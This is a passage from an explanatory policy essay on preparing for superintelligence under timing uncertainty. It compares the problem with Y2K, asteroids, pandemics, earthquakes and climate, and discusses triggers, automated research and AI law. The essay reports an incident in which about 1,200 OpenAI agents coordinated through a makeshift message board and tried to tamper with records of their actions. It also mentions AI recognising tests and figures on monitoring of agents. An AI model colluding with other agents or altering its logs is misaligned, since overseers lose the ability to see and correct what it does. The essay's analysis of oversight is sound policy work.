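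The committee gave several explanations for why other countries had few problems. Late starters could use American software tools and experience, and multinational companies had repaired their own systems wherever they operated. Some countries turned their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem. Quiggin replies that if borrowing other countries' work was so effective, Australia should have done it too. But countries could borrow that work only because somebody had already done it. Most plausibly, repairing critical systems was worth the money, but thoroughly checking everything else often wasn't.

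"Fix on failure" is a good policy when failures are small, visible and reversible. Many effects of advanced AI may be like that, such as a chatbot giving customers the wrong refund. But the policy is useless against a failure that leaves nobody able to repair the damage, so planners have to separate the two kinds of failure before deciding how much to spend in advance.

### When success looks like a false alarm

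The dispute over Y2K illustrates what people often call the prevention paradox, in which a successful precaution removes the evidence that anyone needed it. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, who introduced the term, used it to mean something else, that a measure can greatly help a population while doing little for each person in it.) In Quiggin's sceptical version of the point, advocates of a full repair programme risked little, because they could credit the programme if no serious failures followed.

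After thorough preparation, a quiet outcome is only weak evidence that a danger wasn't real. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real. A thorough programme gives a 95% chance that nothing bad will happen if it is, and nothing bad will happen anyway if it isn't. After a quiet outcome, the official should still think there was a 49% chance that the danger was real. If the country had done nothing, and a real danger would have had only a 10% chance of passing quietly, the same outcome should lower the estimate to 9%.

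Most of the evidence therefore comes from places that didn't prepare, which is why Italy is Quiggin's best argument. Superintelligence may not allow such a comparison, because a system that escaped human control would threaten prepared and unprepared countries alike. Planners can still create comparisons for smaller dangers. A health ministry that plans to strengthen hospitals' computer systems over three years, for instance, could choose at random which hospitals go first and count the successful attacks on each group. Australia set up no such comparison for Y2K. It spent an estimated A$12 billion, and Quiggin found that the 17-page official account of the results didn't compare costs and benefits.

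He also explains that few people objected because a manager who argued for fixing on failure would get little credit for the savings but a lot of blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, if something broke. This pushed organisations towards spending too much. He suggests appointing official sceptics, like the "devil's advocate" who used to argue against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church.

Preparation for superintelligence would benefit from such sceptics, but AI companies mostly have an incentive to spend too little on safety. A firm with a Y2K fault had good reason to pay for repairs because it stood to lose its own payroll and customers. AI companies face a free-rider problem, so they are unlikely to overspend on safety in the same way.

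### Asteroids: a forecast whose odds changed

One objection to Russell's comparison of superintelligence to an asteroid was that astronomers would know the asteroid's path. They would know it only because they have searched for asteroids. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and it reached this goal in about 2010. In 2005 Congress required it to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by then it had found fewer than half.

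Detecting an asteroid early matters because a small push shifts it further the longer it has to travel. If a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second ten years before impact, the asteroid will end up about 3,000 kilometres from where it would have been, and orbital effects tend to increase that distance. The same push one year before impact moves it only about 300 kilometres, a small fraction of the Earth's radius.

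NASA tested the method in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one and was no danger to anyone. The impact shortened each orbit by 32 minutes, from 11 hours and 55 minutes. NASA would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. The change was so large partly because the debris that flew off gave the asteroid an extra push, which nobody could have calculated reliably without a test. The mission cost a little over $300 million.

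AI researchers can also rehearse on systems that are not yet dangerous, for example by checking whether their monitoring catches a model that they have told to misbehave. The results may carry over less well than those of asteroid tests, because all asteroids obey the same physics, while a more capable AI may behave in new ways or recognise that it is being tested.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is the closest real case to a predicted arrival whose odds kept changing. A telescope in Chile found it in December 2024. It was about the size of a 15-storey building, and early observations showed that it could hit the Earth in December 2032. At the end of January 2025 the estimated chance of impact passed 1%, which triggered a formal international warning. The estimate reached 3.1% in mid-February, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*, and within about a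 week more observations had reduced it to almost zero.

The asteroid could still have hit the Moon. NASA (2025) raised the odds of a lunar impact from 3.8% to 4.3% in June, after the James Webb Space Telescope had reduced the uncertainty about the asteroid's position in 2032 by nearly 20%. In March 2026, after two more observations, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact and stressed that the asteroid's path had not changed; astronomers just knew it more precisely. *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won't Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (AAS Nova, 2026) reports that the asteroid will pass the Moon at about 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800, and that the updated calculation also rules out any collision with the Earth for the next 100 years.

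Better data first made the danger look worse because it narrowed the asteroid's possible positions without ruling out a hit. If the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 400,000 kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and the Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, sits on that line, the chance of a hit is about 3.2%. If new observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 6.4%. If the next ones shorten the line so that it no longer reaches the Earth, the chance drops to zero. In most false alarms, the estimated chance of a hit will therefore rise for a while before it falls.

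The astronomers weren't wrong to announce a 3.1% chance of impact. If their estimates are well calibrated, about 31 of every 32 such warnings will end without one. Kokotajlo's forecast similarly gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts by January 2029, so by his own estimate this probably won't happen by then. The astronomers had an easier time explaining that the event they warned about would probably not happen, because they gave a probability from the start and updated it in public every few days.

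Revisions to a good forecast should also have no predictable direction. If astronomers expect tomorrow's estimate to be higher, they should raise today's. The chance that a well-calibrated estimate of 1% will ever climb to 3.1% is at most about one in three. AI forecasters may not meet this standard, because for years they mostly moved their dates earlier. One long run of revisions in the same direction could be bad luck, but it could also mean that the forecasters were slow to take new evidence into account.

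The comparison with asteroids is limited because more telescope time reliably narrows the range of an asteroid's possible positions, while more research on AI might leave the range of arrival dates as wide as before. Astronomers calculate an orbit from known laws, and anyone with the observations can repeat the calculation. AI forecasters rely much more on judgment, and companies keep some of the best evidence to themselves. AI forecasts could also change the arrival date by influencing investors, whereas forecasts don't affect an asteroid's path.

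### Pandemics: certain to return, at no known date

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were for an epidemic. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Both went on to have far more COVID-19 deaths per person than many lower-ranked countries.

Researchers have since checked whether the rankings predicted how countries fared in the pandemic. The largest comparison, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022), covered 177 countries up to September 2021. The researchers adjusted infection rates for factors such as altitude and income, and the share of infected people who died for factors such as age. They found no meaningful link between either measure and 12 indices of preparedness. But countries where people had more trust in each other and their government had fewer infections. If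 the link is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government about 13%.

Other studies have been more favorable to the rankings. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of +0.52), but by July 2021 the correlation had reversed to −0.55. The early results may have been poor partly because better-prepared countries counted their dead more completely. In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, researchers corrected for missing data and for age. Each extra 10% on the index was then associated with a death rate about 10%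 lower 300 days after a country's first case, though the margin of error just reached zero. More complete counting can't be the whole explanation, because Bollyky and colleagues had also corrected for under-reporting.

Wealth may explain more than the scores do. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared deaths in 59 countries with the number expected from earlier trends. Countries with higher scores had fewer extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened a lot when they compared rich and poorer countries separately. Early detection was one of the two parts of the index that still predicted fewer deaths. Overall, the scores seem to measure mainly whether a country is rich and well run. The study used the 2021 edition of the index, so some of the scores may reflect lessons from the pandemic itself.

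A ranking of countries' readiness for superintelligence could easily have the same flaw. It might count safety institutes, published strategies and laws, which are easy to list, without measuring whether officials would act on a warning or whether the public would believe them.

The content of the plans mattered too, and the preparations that helped did not require a forecast of when the pandemic would start. The official British inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planning had concentrated on influenza. South Korea, which had learned from a real outbreak, did better at first. In 2015 MERS, a coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there, and testing was too slow. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and laboratories were using such tests within weeks of the first COVID-19 case.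 General research also helped. Scientists who had studied the MERS virus already knew how to stabilise the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and several of the main COVID-19 vaccines used their method.

Funding has been much less steady than the danger. The usual name for the pattern is "panic and neglect", a phrase that already appeared in the title of the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness' *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* three years before COVID-19. Micah, Bhangdia and colleagues (2023), in *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, cite figures for international spending on preparedness:

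- $0.18 billion in 2013, before the large Ebola epidemic in West Africa
- $1.01 billion in 2015, during the epidemic
- $0.48 billion in 2017, after it had ended

Donors estimate that in 2020 and 2021 they gave poorer countries $37.8 billion for the health response to COVID-19 and $1.8 billion to prepare for later pandemics. Total international health aid fell by 21% in 2025, the largest drop on record, according to *Financing fragility and pandemic preparedness in Central Asia*. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board concluded in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (May 2026) that the world is no safer than it was a decade ago. The board's mandate ends this year, and it has asked governments to create a permanent successor.

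*Responding to Pandemic Risk* lists several causes of the cycle. Governments underestimate the risk, their budgets are tight, they gain little from paying for protection that other countries share, and it is hard to prepare for a threat that is still hypothetical. All of these causes apply to superintelligence, and the last applies more strongly because superintelligence, unlike a pandemic, has never occurred.

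Preparing for pandemics would cost much less than the losses expected from them. The National Academy of Medicine's *High Level Independent Panel Calls for Urgent Action from G20* reports that a panel set up by the G20 group of large economies wants every country to spend at least 0.1–0.2% of GDP a year on pandemics, and that the panel estimates future pandemics will cost more than $700 billion a year on average. With world GDP at roughly $115 trillion, the proposed minimum comes to $115–230 billion a year, which would pay for itself if it prevented between a sixth and a third of the losses.

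International rules have also come slowly. The World Health Organization's member states adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after COVID-19 appeared. They have still not finished its annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them, and now hope to adopt it in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be over seven years after the start of a pandemic that killed millions. If governments began work on an AI agreement today and took as long, they would finish in 2034. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 63% chance that AI will match top experts before then, and even Ord's much later forecast leaves a substantial risk that the agreement would come too late.

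A country that neglects to prepare for pandemics can usually correct its plans after an outbreak shows which ones failed. A society that loses control of a superintelligence may not get another chance. Planners will have to learn what they can from smaller AI accidents and use them to correct their plans, as South Korea did after its 2015 MERS outbreak.

### Earthquakes and volcanoes: protection that needs no date

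Seismologists can estimate the chance of an earthquake over decades, but they cannot predict the day. The US Geological Survey, for example, gave a 72% chance of at least one damaging earthquake in the San Francisco area between 2014 and 2043. Engineers can write a building code from such estimates without knowing which year the earthquake will come. Suppose a building will stand for 50 years in a place where a strong earthquake has a 1% chance each year. The chance of at least one in the building's lifetime is about 39%. If a stronger frame would prevent damage worth 30% of the building's value, it saves about 12% of that value on average, so it is well worth adding 2% to the cost of construction.

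Real building codes look similarly worthwhile. In 2019 the US National Institute of Building Sciences estimated that adopting modern codes saves about $12 in earthquake losses for every dollar it costs. In early 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti, which had no effective building code, while a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed around 500. The comparison exaggerates the effect of codes, because Haiti's earthquake struck close to its crowded capital and Chile is much richer. But Chile had been tightening its rules since the 1930s, usually after a disaster, and its law makes the first seller of a building liable for structural defects for ten years.

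A building code protects people only if someone enforces it. Turkey had a modern code when earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people there in February 2023, but it had repeatedly granted amnesties that let owners of illegal buildings register them for a fee.

Some preparations for superintelligence, like building codes, are useful no matter when the danger comes. Hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail will be safer whether AI-assisted attacks peak in 2027 or 2040, and safer against ordinary criminals too. If a city replaces 2% of its buildings each year, a new building code covers only about a fifth of them after ten years. A rule for new AI models could cover most of what people use within a year or two, because AI companies replace their leading models within months. Power stations and hospitals replace their equipment much more slowly, which is a reason to start with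 them.

The greatest difference between earthquakes and AI threats is that AI threats can adapt to defences. A building code that makes 95% of a city's buildings safe prevents most earthquake deaths. A human attacker with AI tools, or an AI pursuing its own goals, could search for the 5% of targets that are still vulnerable, attack those first, and change methods when defenders fix them. Defences against such attackers need constant testing by people trying to break them.

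Unlike earthquakes, volcanoes often give some warning, and officials have to decide how much to do about it. The mayor in Ord's essay for Forethought was wrong to ignore a 20% chance of eruption, but treating the eruption as certain would also be a mistake. Suppose an eruption would cause 100 units of harm. Sirens and an evacuation plan cost 1 unit and would prevent 60. Moving the whole town away permanently costs 40 and would prevent 95. At a 20% chance of eruption, the sirens and plan would prevent 12 units of harm on average, well above their cost, but the move would prevent only 19, less than half its cost. The sirens and plan are worthwhile if the chance is above 1.7%, and the move only if it is above 42%. The same forecast can therefore justify taking some measures immediately and delaying others until the signs are stronger.

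Officials facing a possible eruption have evacuated people unnecessarily and have also waited too long. In 1976 a volcano on the French island of Guadeloupe showed signs of erupting, and the authorities moved more than 70,000 people away for months. The major eruption they feared never came. In 1985 Colombian officials had a map of the areas that mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz would threaten, but they put off an evacuation. Mudflows killed about 23,000 people, most of them in one town. The volcanologist Barry Voight later concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to risk a false alarm.

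The response to Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991 went much better. Scientists published a scale of five alert levels, and officials widened the evacuation zone in steps, from 10 kilometres around the summit to 40, as the signs of an eruption grew stronger. The US Geological Survey estimates that this saved at least 5,000 lives. A similar scale for AI could start with modest measures at early signs and move to drastic ones when the signs are clear. But the scientists at Pinatubo knew what had happened before eruptions at many other volcanoes. Nobody has such a record for superintelligence, so the first alert levels will be partly guesswork.

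### Climate change: a cause people control

Climate change has no arrival date, because its harm grows with every tonne of greenhouse gas in the air. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* notes that the likely mechanism also depends on when the damage occurs. Very large damage within the next decade would probably come from a feedback that scientists had not foreseen, whereas damage late in the century could come from accumulated emissions alone. Similarly, if superintelligence arrives within two years, the cause will probably be an intelligence explosion, but if it takes thirty, there may have been time for a slower route, and the two call for different preparations.

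Human emissions cause climate change, so governments can set targets for cutting them. The United Kingdom's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires ministers to cap total emissions for each five-year period about twelve years before it begins. An independent committee reports on progress, and in 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting its targets were unlawful. By 2024 British emissions were about half their 1990 level. The Act doesn't account for the whole fall, since power stations had begun switching from coal to gas long before it passed and some heavy industry moved abroad. But it gave each government a measurable duty that its successor inherited, which is useful for any danger that outlasts a term of office.

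Binding international targets for emissions have worked less well. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set them for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 obliges countries to submit a plan every five years, but lets them choose their own targets and doesn't penalise them for falling short. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Countries have known the cause and been able to stop it, but that has not been enough when stopping is expensive and rivals might carry on.

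People also disagree about how much individuals should do to cut emissions, and BP made the dispute worse by promoting the personal carbon footprint. Personal choices make some difference. In 2017 Seth Wynes and Kimberly Nicholas estimated that living without a car saves about 2.4 tonnes of greenhouse gas a year and that avoiding one return transatlantic flight saves 1.6. The pandemic then tested how far changes in behaviour can go. In 2020 billions of people stopped commuting and flying, but global carbon dioxide emissions fell by only about 5%, because the power stations, steelworks and heating systems were still in use. Emissions had largely recovered a year later.

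The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments, estimated in 2022 that changes in how people use energy, goods and services could cut emissions in the relevant sectors by 40–70% by 2050. Most of these changes depend on somebody else providing railways, insulated homes and cleaner equipment. Individuals can demand these as voters and choose them once they are available. Advice about preparing for superintelligence has the same limits, because a household can learn to use AI well but can't choose a safer AI system unless a developer has built one and somebody trustworthy has tested it.

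Climate policy has two advantages that AI policy lacks. First, governments can measure emissions in tonnes, while there is no agreed unit for dangerous AI capability. Second, partial success helps, because the planet warms less even if only half the world's countries cut their emissions. With AI, a single developer could still build a dangerous system even if half of all developers showed restraint.

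## What institutions can prepare before the date is known

Like building codes, some preparations for superintelligence are useful without knowing when they will be needed. Others make sense only if superintelligence comes soon, or only if it doesn't. Institutions need a way to tell these apart and to respond quickly when the evidence changes.

### The costs of acting too early and too late

People often argue that governments should plan for an early arrival because preparing too little would be far worse than preparing too much. In RAND's April study, Sarma and colleagues describe both cases. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while regulators improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a government that began preparing in the 2020s will only have paid early for testers, technical staff and monitoring, which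 are useful anyway.

Early action also has drawbacks that are hard to see, partly because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Premature rules may favour large companies that can afford to comply, hinder open models, and hold back defensive uses of AI. The argument that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too early also has no clear limit, since anyone can cite a small chance of catastrophe to defend almost any expense.

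Sarma and colleagues therefore look first for robust measures, those worth taking whether superintelligence arrives early or late. Their list for governments includes technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums where countries can coordinate. These should remain useful even if a completely different kind of AI replaces today's. Other measures depend on when superintelligence arrives. A government that soon imposes strict safety requirements is assuming an early arrival, while one that takes a wait-and-see approach to jobs is assuming a late one. Governments should say openly which assumption they are making and decide when to revisit it.

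The robust measures are a good place to start, but nearly all of them are ways to gather information, and none would stop a company from training a dangerous system. A government that adopted only these might see the danger and have no legal means of responding. Some of the measures also take a long time to put in place. A few leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of these preparations won't be ready if that is right, and they recommend starting with whatever can be done quickly.

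They also recommend using different signals for different kinds of policy.

| Policy area | What should prompt action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated ability, even in an unreleased model | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research and innovation | Nothing; funding should be steady | Training and research programmes take years, and stopping and starting them is wasteful |
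| Jobs and wages | Measured changes in employment, pay and productivity | Officials can observe these and adjust their response |

Governments can wait for evidence of AI's effect on jobs before they pay out money, but they need to set up the programs earlier, because extra unemployment insurance, places on retraining courses, and benefits that follow workers from job to job all take years of legislation and administration. Retraining might not help much if AI automated a wide range of office work very quickly, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

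The advice on innovation is less convincing. Sarma and colleagues write mainly for the American government and want it to stay ahead of its rivals. But public money that makes AI more capable may also make superintelligence arrive sooner, leaving less time for everything else in the table. Steady funding is easier to justify for safety research and testing than for AI research in general.

### How AI research could feed on itself

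How much time institutions have to respond depends heavily on whether automated research accelerates. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI that gets better at research adds to a company's research workforce, and the larger workforce then builds better AI. Software improvements matter most at first, because a company can put a better model to work almost immediately, while better chips need new factories.

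Chan and colleagues estimate that AI could add the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people who do this work at the leading companies now. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and AI models use around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models.

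More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas get harder to find once people have used up the easy ones. The model that Chan and colleagues use to weigh these two effects is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

*A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is the amount of research labour. *λ* measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). The returns to research effort, *r*, are *λ*/*β*. As *A* increases, its growth rate rises if *r* is above 1, stays constant if *r* is 1, and falls if *r* is below 1.

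Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates. The table shows the next few doublings for three values of *r*. The first value is the average of the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, and the last is an illustration.

| *r* | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.5 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 23 months |
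| 0.61 | 13 months | 42 months |

In the first case, AI would be progressing ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take five weeks. An agency that needs two years to write a rule would finish long after the AI it meant to regulate was obsolete. The equation cannot hold for long, though, because with these numbers it predicts infinite progress after about 19 months, and *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

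The evidence that *r* is above 1 is suggestive but weak. Studies of three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three the plausible range goes below 1, in one case to 0.38. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which may have made software research look more productive than it was. Most estimates leave out the later stages of training, and including them could raise *r*.

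Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and colleagues. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Training runs can take three months or more, which may also limit the pace of research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Outsiders can't judge this finding because Anthropic, as Mowshowitz points out, redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

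### Visibility, control and adaptation

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prioritize finding out how far companies have automated their research, creating the means to slow or redirect an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects.

The first is urgent because companies use their new models internally before they sell them, so research could become largely automated without outsiders noticing. Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard figures to governments and auditors. One is how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help estimate *r*. Others are the share of research contributions from AI and how fast algorithms become more efficient. Companies would also report how they decide to use a new model more widely internally, and any incidents that follow.

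Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which describes how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports some of the results in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a person. A regulator who saw such figures every month could tell whether human oversight was keeping up, and could ask questions if flagged conversations rose to a million a week while people still read only 50.

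Published figures are more credible if outsiders can check them. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside some AI companies and mention the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model. The commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant and moves them after seven years at most so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

The second priority is control. A government could require a company to have good monitoring before it expands its automated research, or to run certain tests on networks with no outside connection. It could also agree with data centres in advance on how to pause a particular research project in an emergency.

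The break-in at Hugging Face shows why such arrangements might be necessary. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete their tests separately, but according to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. In such an incident, officials who still had to work out whom to call and what they could legally order would lose time.

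Powers like these are easy to misuse. For example, a government could slow down every company except one it favoured. Chan and colleagues also want countries to reduce the risk of war by sharing incident reports, making clear how they would respond if a rival expanded automated research, and rehearsing a crisis in war games.

The third priority, adaptation, includes emergency plans for mass job losses, an international crisis or a loss of control over AI. It also includes medical defences against AI-designed diseases and the use of AI to speed up government. Some proposals are meant to preserve limits on power. Governments could require their own AI systems to obey the law, and they could make sure that legislatures, courts and ordinary citizens have AI tools good enough to detect abuses.

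Visibility is the cheapest of the three and makes the other two easier. But a government shouldn't wait for better information before adapting, because building vaccine factories or creating new legal safeguards usually takes much longer than setting up a reporting system.

### Which problems can wait for AI's help?

If AI will soon be very good at solving problems, some preparations may be a waste of effort. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it makes little sense to spend much more now on searching for drugs by hand if AI is about to make the search far faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for molecular manufacturing and technologies that reshape people's preferences, because these will probably come late in an intelligence explosion, although they think a few people should develop expertise in them.

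Their reasoning implies a simple test. A task can wait if

time until AI can help + time the task takes with AI's help < time until people need the result

Suppose a country expects that in two years AI will be able to design a vaccine in days, and that in four years there will be a serious AI-assisted biological threat. The design work can wait. But if a factory takes three years to build, even with AI to plan it, waiting for that AI would mean finishing the factory in year five, a year after the threat is expected. The country should start building now, and should choose a factory that can make many kinds of vaccine.

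Some problems fail the test because they arrive before AI can help with them. People trying to seize power could use AI far less capable than superintelligence, and if they succeeded, they would control any more capable AI that came later. AI may also distort public debate before anyone has AI that can reliably repair it.

Other problems arise later but can only be dealt with early. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so the people in charge during an intelligence explosion may already be in office when it begins. Precedents also last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to reach major new agreements about outer space around 2027, and the previous agreement of similar importance has been in force for nearly sixty years.

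While nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country would rather be sure of 20% of the world's power and resources than have a 20% chance of all of them. If the value of resources rises with their square root, for instance, and having all of them is worth 1, the certain share is worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make this bargain. It may also have little reason to keep a promise it made earlier, so the promise is much more useful if each side can verify and enforce it.

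Early preparation can also help governments benefit from AI sooner. At a critical moment, procurement rules or worries about confidential data may prevent officials from using the best systems, and officials may not trust the advice they get. A government could address these obstacles now by approving secure systems and letting its staff practise with them. It could also encourage the development of AI that gives candid advice, since flattery would be of little use to a minister in a crisis.

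The test depends on a guess about when useful AI help will arrive, and it assumes that people can trust that help. If they can't, perhaps because the AI is misaligned, the first term becomes very large and far fewer tasks can wait. Institutions therefore have good reason to put off only tasks that people could still finish in time without AI.

### Do triggers work?

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that starts a planned response or a review. Sarma and colleagues want governments to set triggers, such as the point at which AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations, outgrown tests designed to last for years and gained consumers very quickly, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. The right threshold is hard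 to choose in advance, and people argue about what it means when AI reaches it.

Their own example, Anthropic, shows that how close a company is to the trigger depends on what "substantially automated" means. IT之家 explains that Anthropic grades its research on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The share that AI "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. AI does none of the work with full autonomy, but it at least "collaborates" on over 90%. Anthropic is therefore about halfway to the 50% trigger if AI has to lead the work, and far beyond it if collaboration is enough.

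The measurement has other weaknesses. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One copy of Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and another judged how automated they were. This makes frequent measurement inexpensive, but an outsider would want people to check a sample of the grades.

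Even with an agreed definition, it is hard to say when AI will lead half of the work. The share will reach 50% in January 2027 if it keeps rising by five percentage points a month, but it passed 50% in September if it kept multiplying as fast as it did between March and August. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

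A trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a government wants new safeguards in place by the time AI leads half of the research, and needs six months to introduce them. If AI's share rises by five percentage points a month, the government should start when it reaches 20%. Assuming a steady rise between the two published figures, Anthropic passed 20% in July, but it didn't publish the August figure until 18 September.

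Companies have triggers too. Anthropic's safety policy treats a "dramatic acceleration" of research, defined as a doubling of the pace of progress, as an early warning. In February the company concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. It based this mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had reached the top of most of its tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In May, METR (2026) judged that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The sample was small, and earlier research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably.

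By August Anthropic was much closer to the threshold. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

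In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that it looked as though they had. The pace is very hard to measure precisely. Lorica notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

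Other measures could give a very different impression. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but research is nowhere near eight times as fast. Experts also disagree about how to convert one measure into another. When staff reported that the model Claude Mythos made them about four times as productive, Anthropic estimated that they would need a gain roughly ten times larger to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replied that making the staff work five times as fast would probably be enough.

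These cases suggest that crossing a threshold should trigger a review but not, by itself, a drastic response. METR thought the risk was low even though Anthropic might have passed its warning level. But a review can stall in argument over whether the number is 1.9 or 2.1. Institutions can guard against this by deciding in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. This rule is sensible when the burden of the safeguards is small compared with the harm they might prevent, but more burdensome measures need stronger evidence.

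Someone also has to watch for the trigger. At OpenAI this was largely the job of the Preparedness team, which the company created in 2023 to study threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that escapes control. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Even in the newspaper's account, the work passed to existing teams that deal separately with biological, cyber and other dangers, according to PCWPlus' *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*.

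It matters more that someone still has the authority to delay a model than who assesses each danger, although specialists may well do that better than a general team. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework requires safeguards even during development if a model reaches a "critical" level of cyber ability. Deciding whether a model has reached that level takes judgment, and the people who decide need protection from commercial pressure. A law could require each company to name the person responsible for the decision and to tell the regulator when that person changes.

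### What the law requires in late 2026

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the laws' main requirements. The federal government has relied on an executive order, while the European Union has the broadest law.

| Measure | In force | Main requirements for developers |
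|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other states, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| US executive order | June 2026 | None, but developers can volunteer to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release |
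| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |

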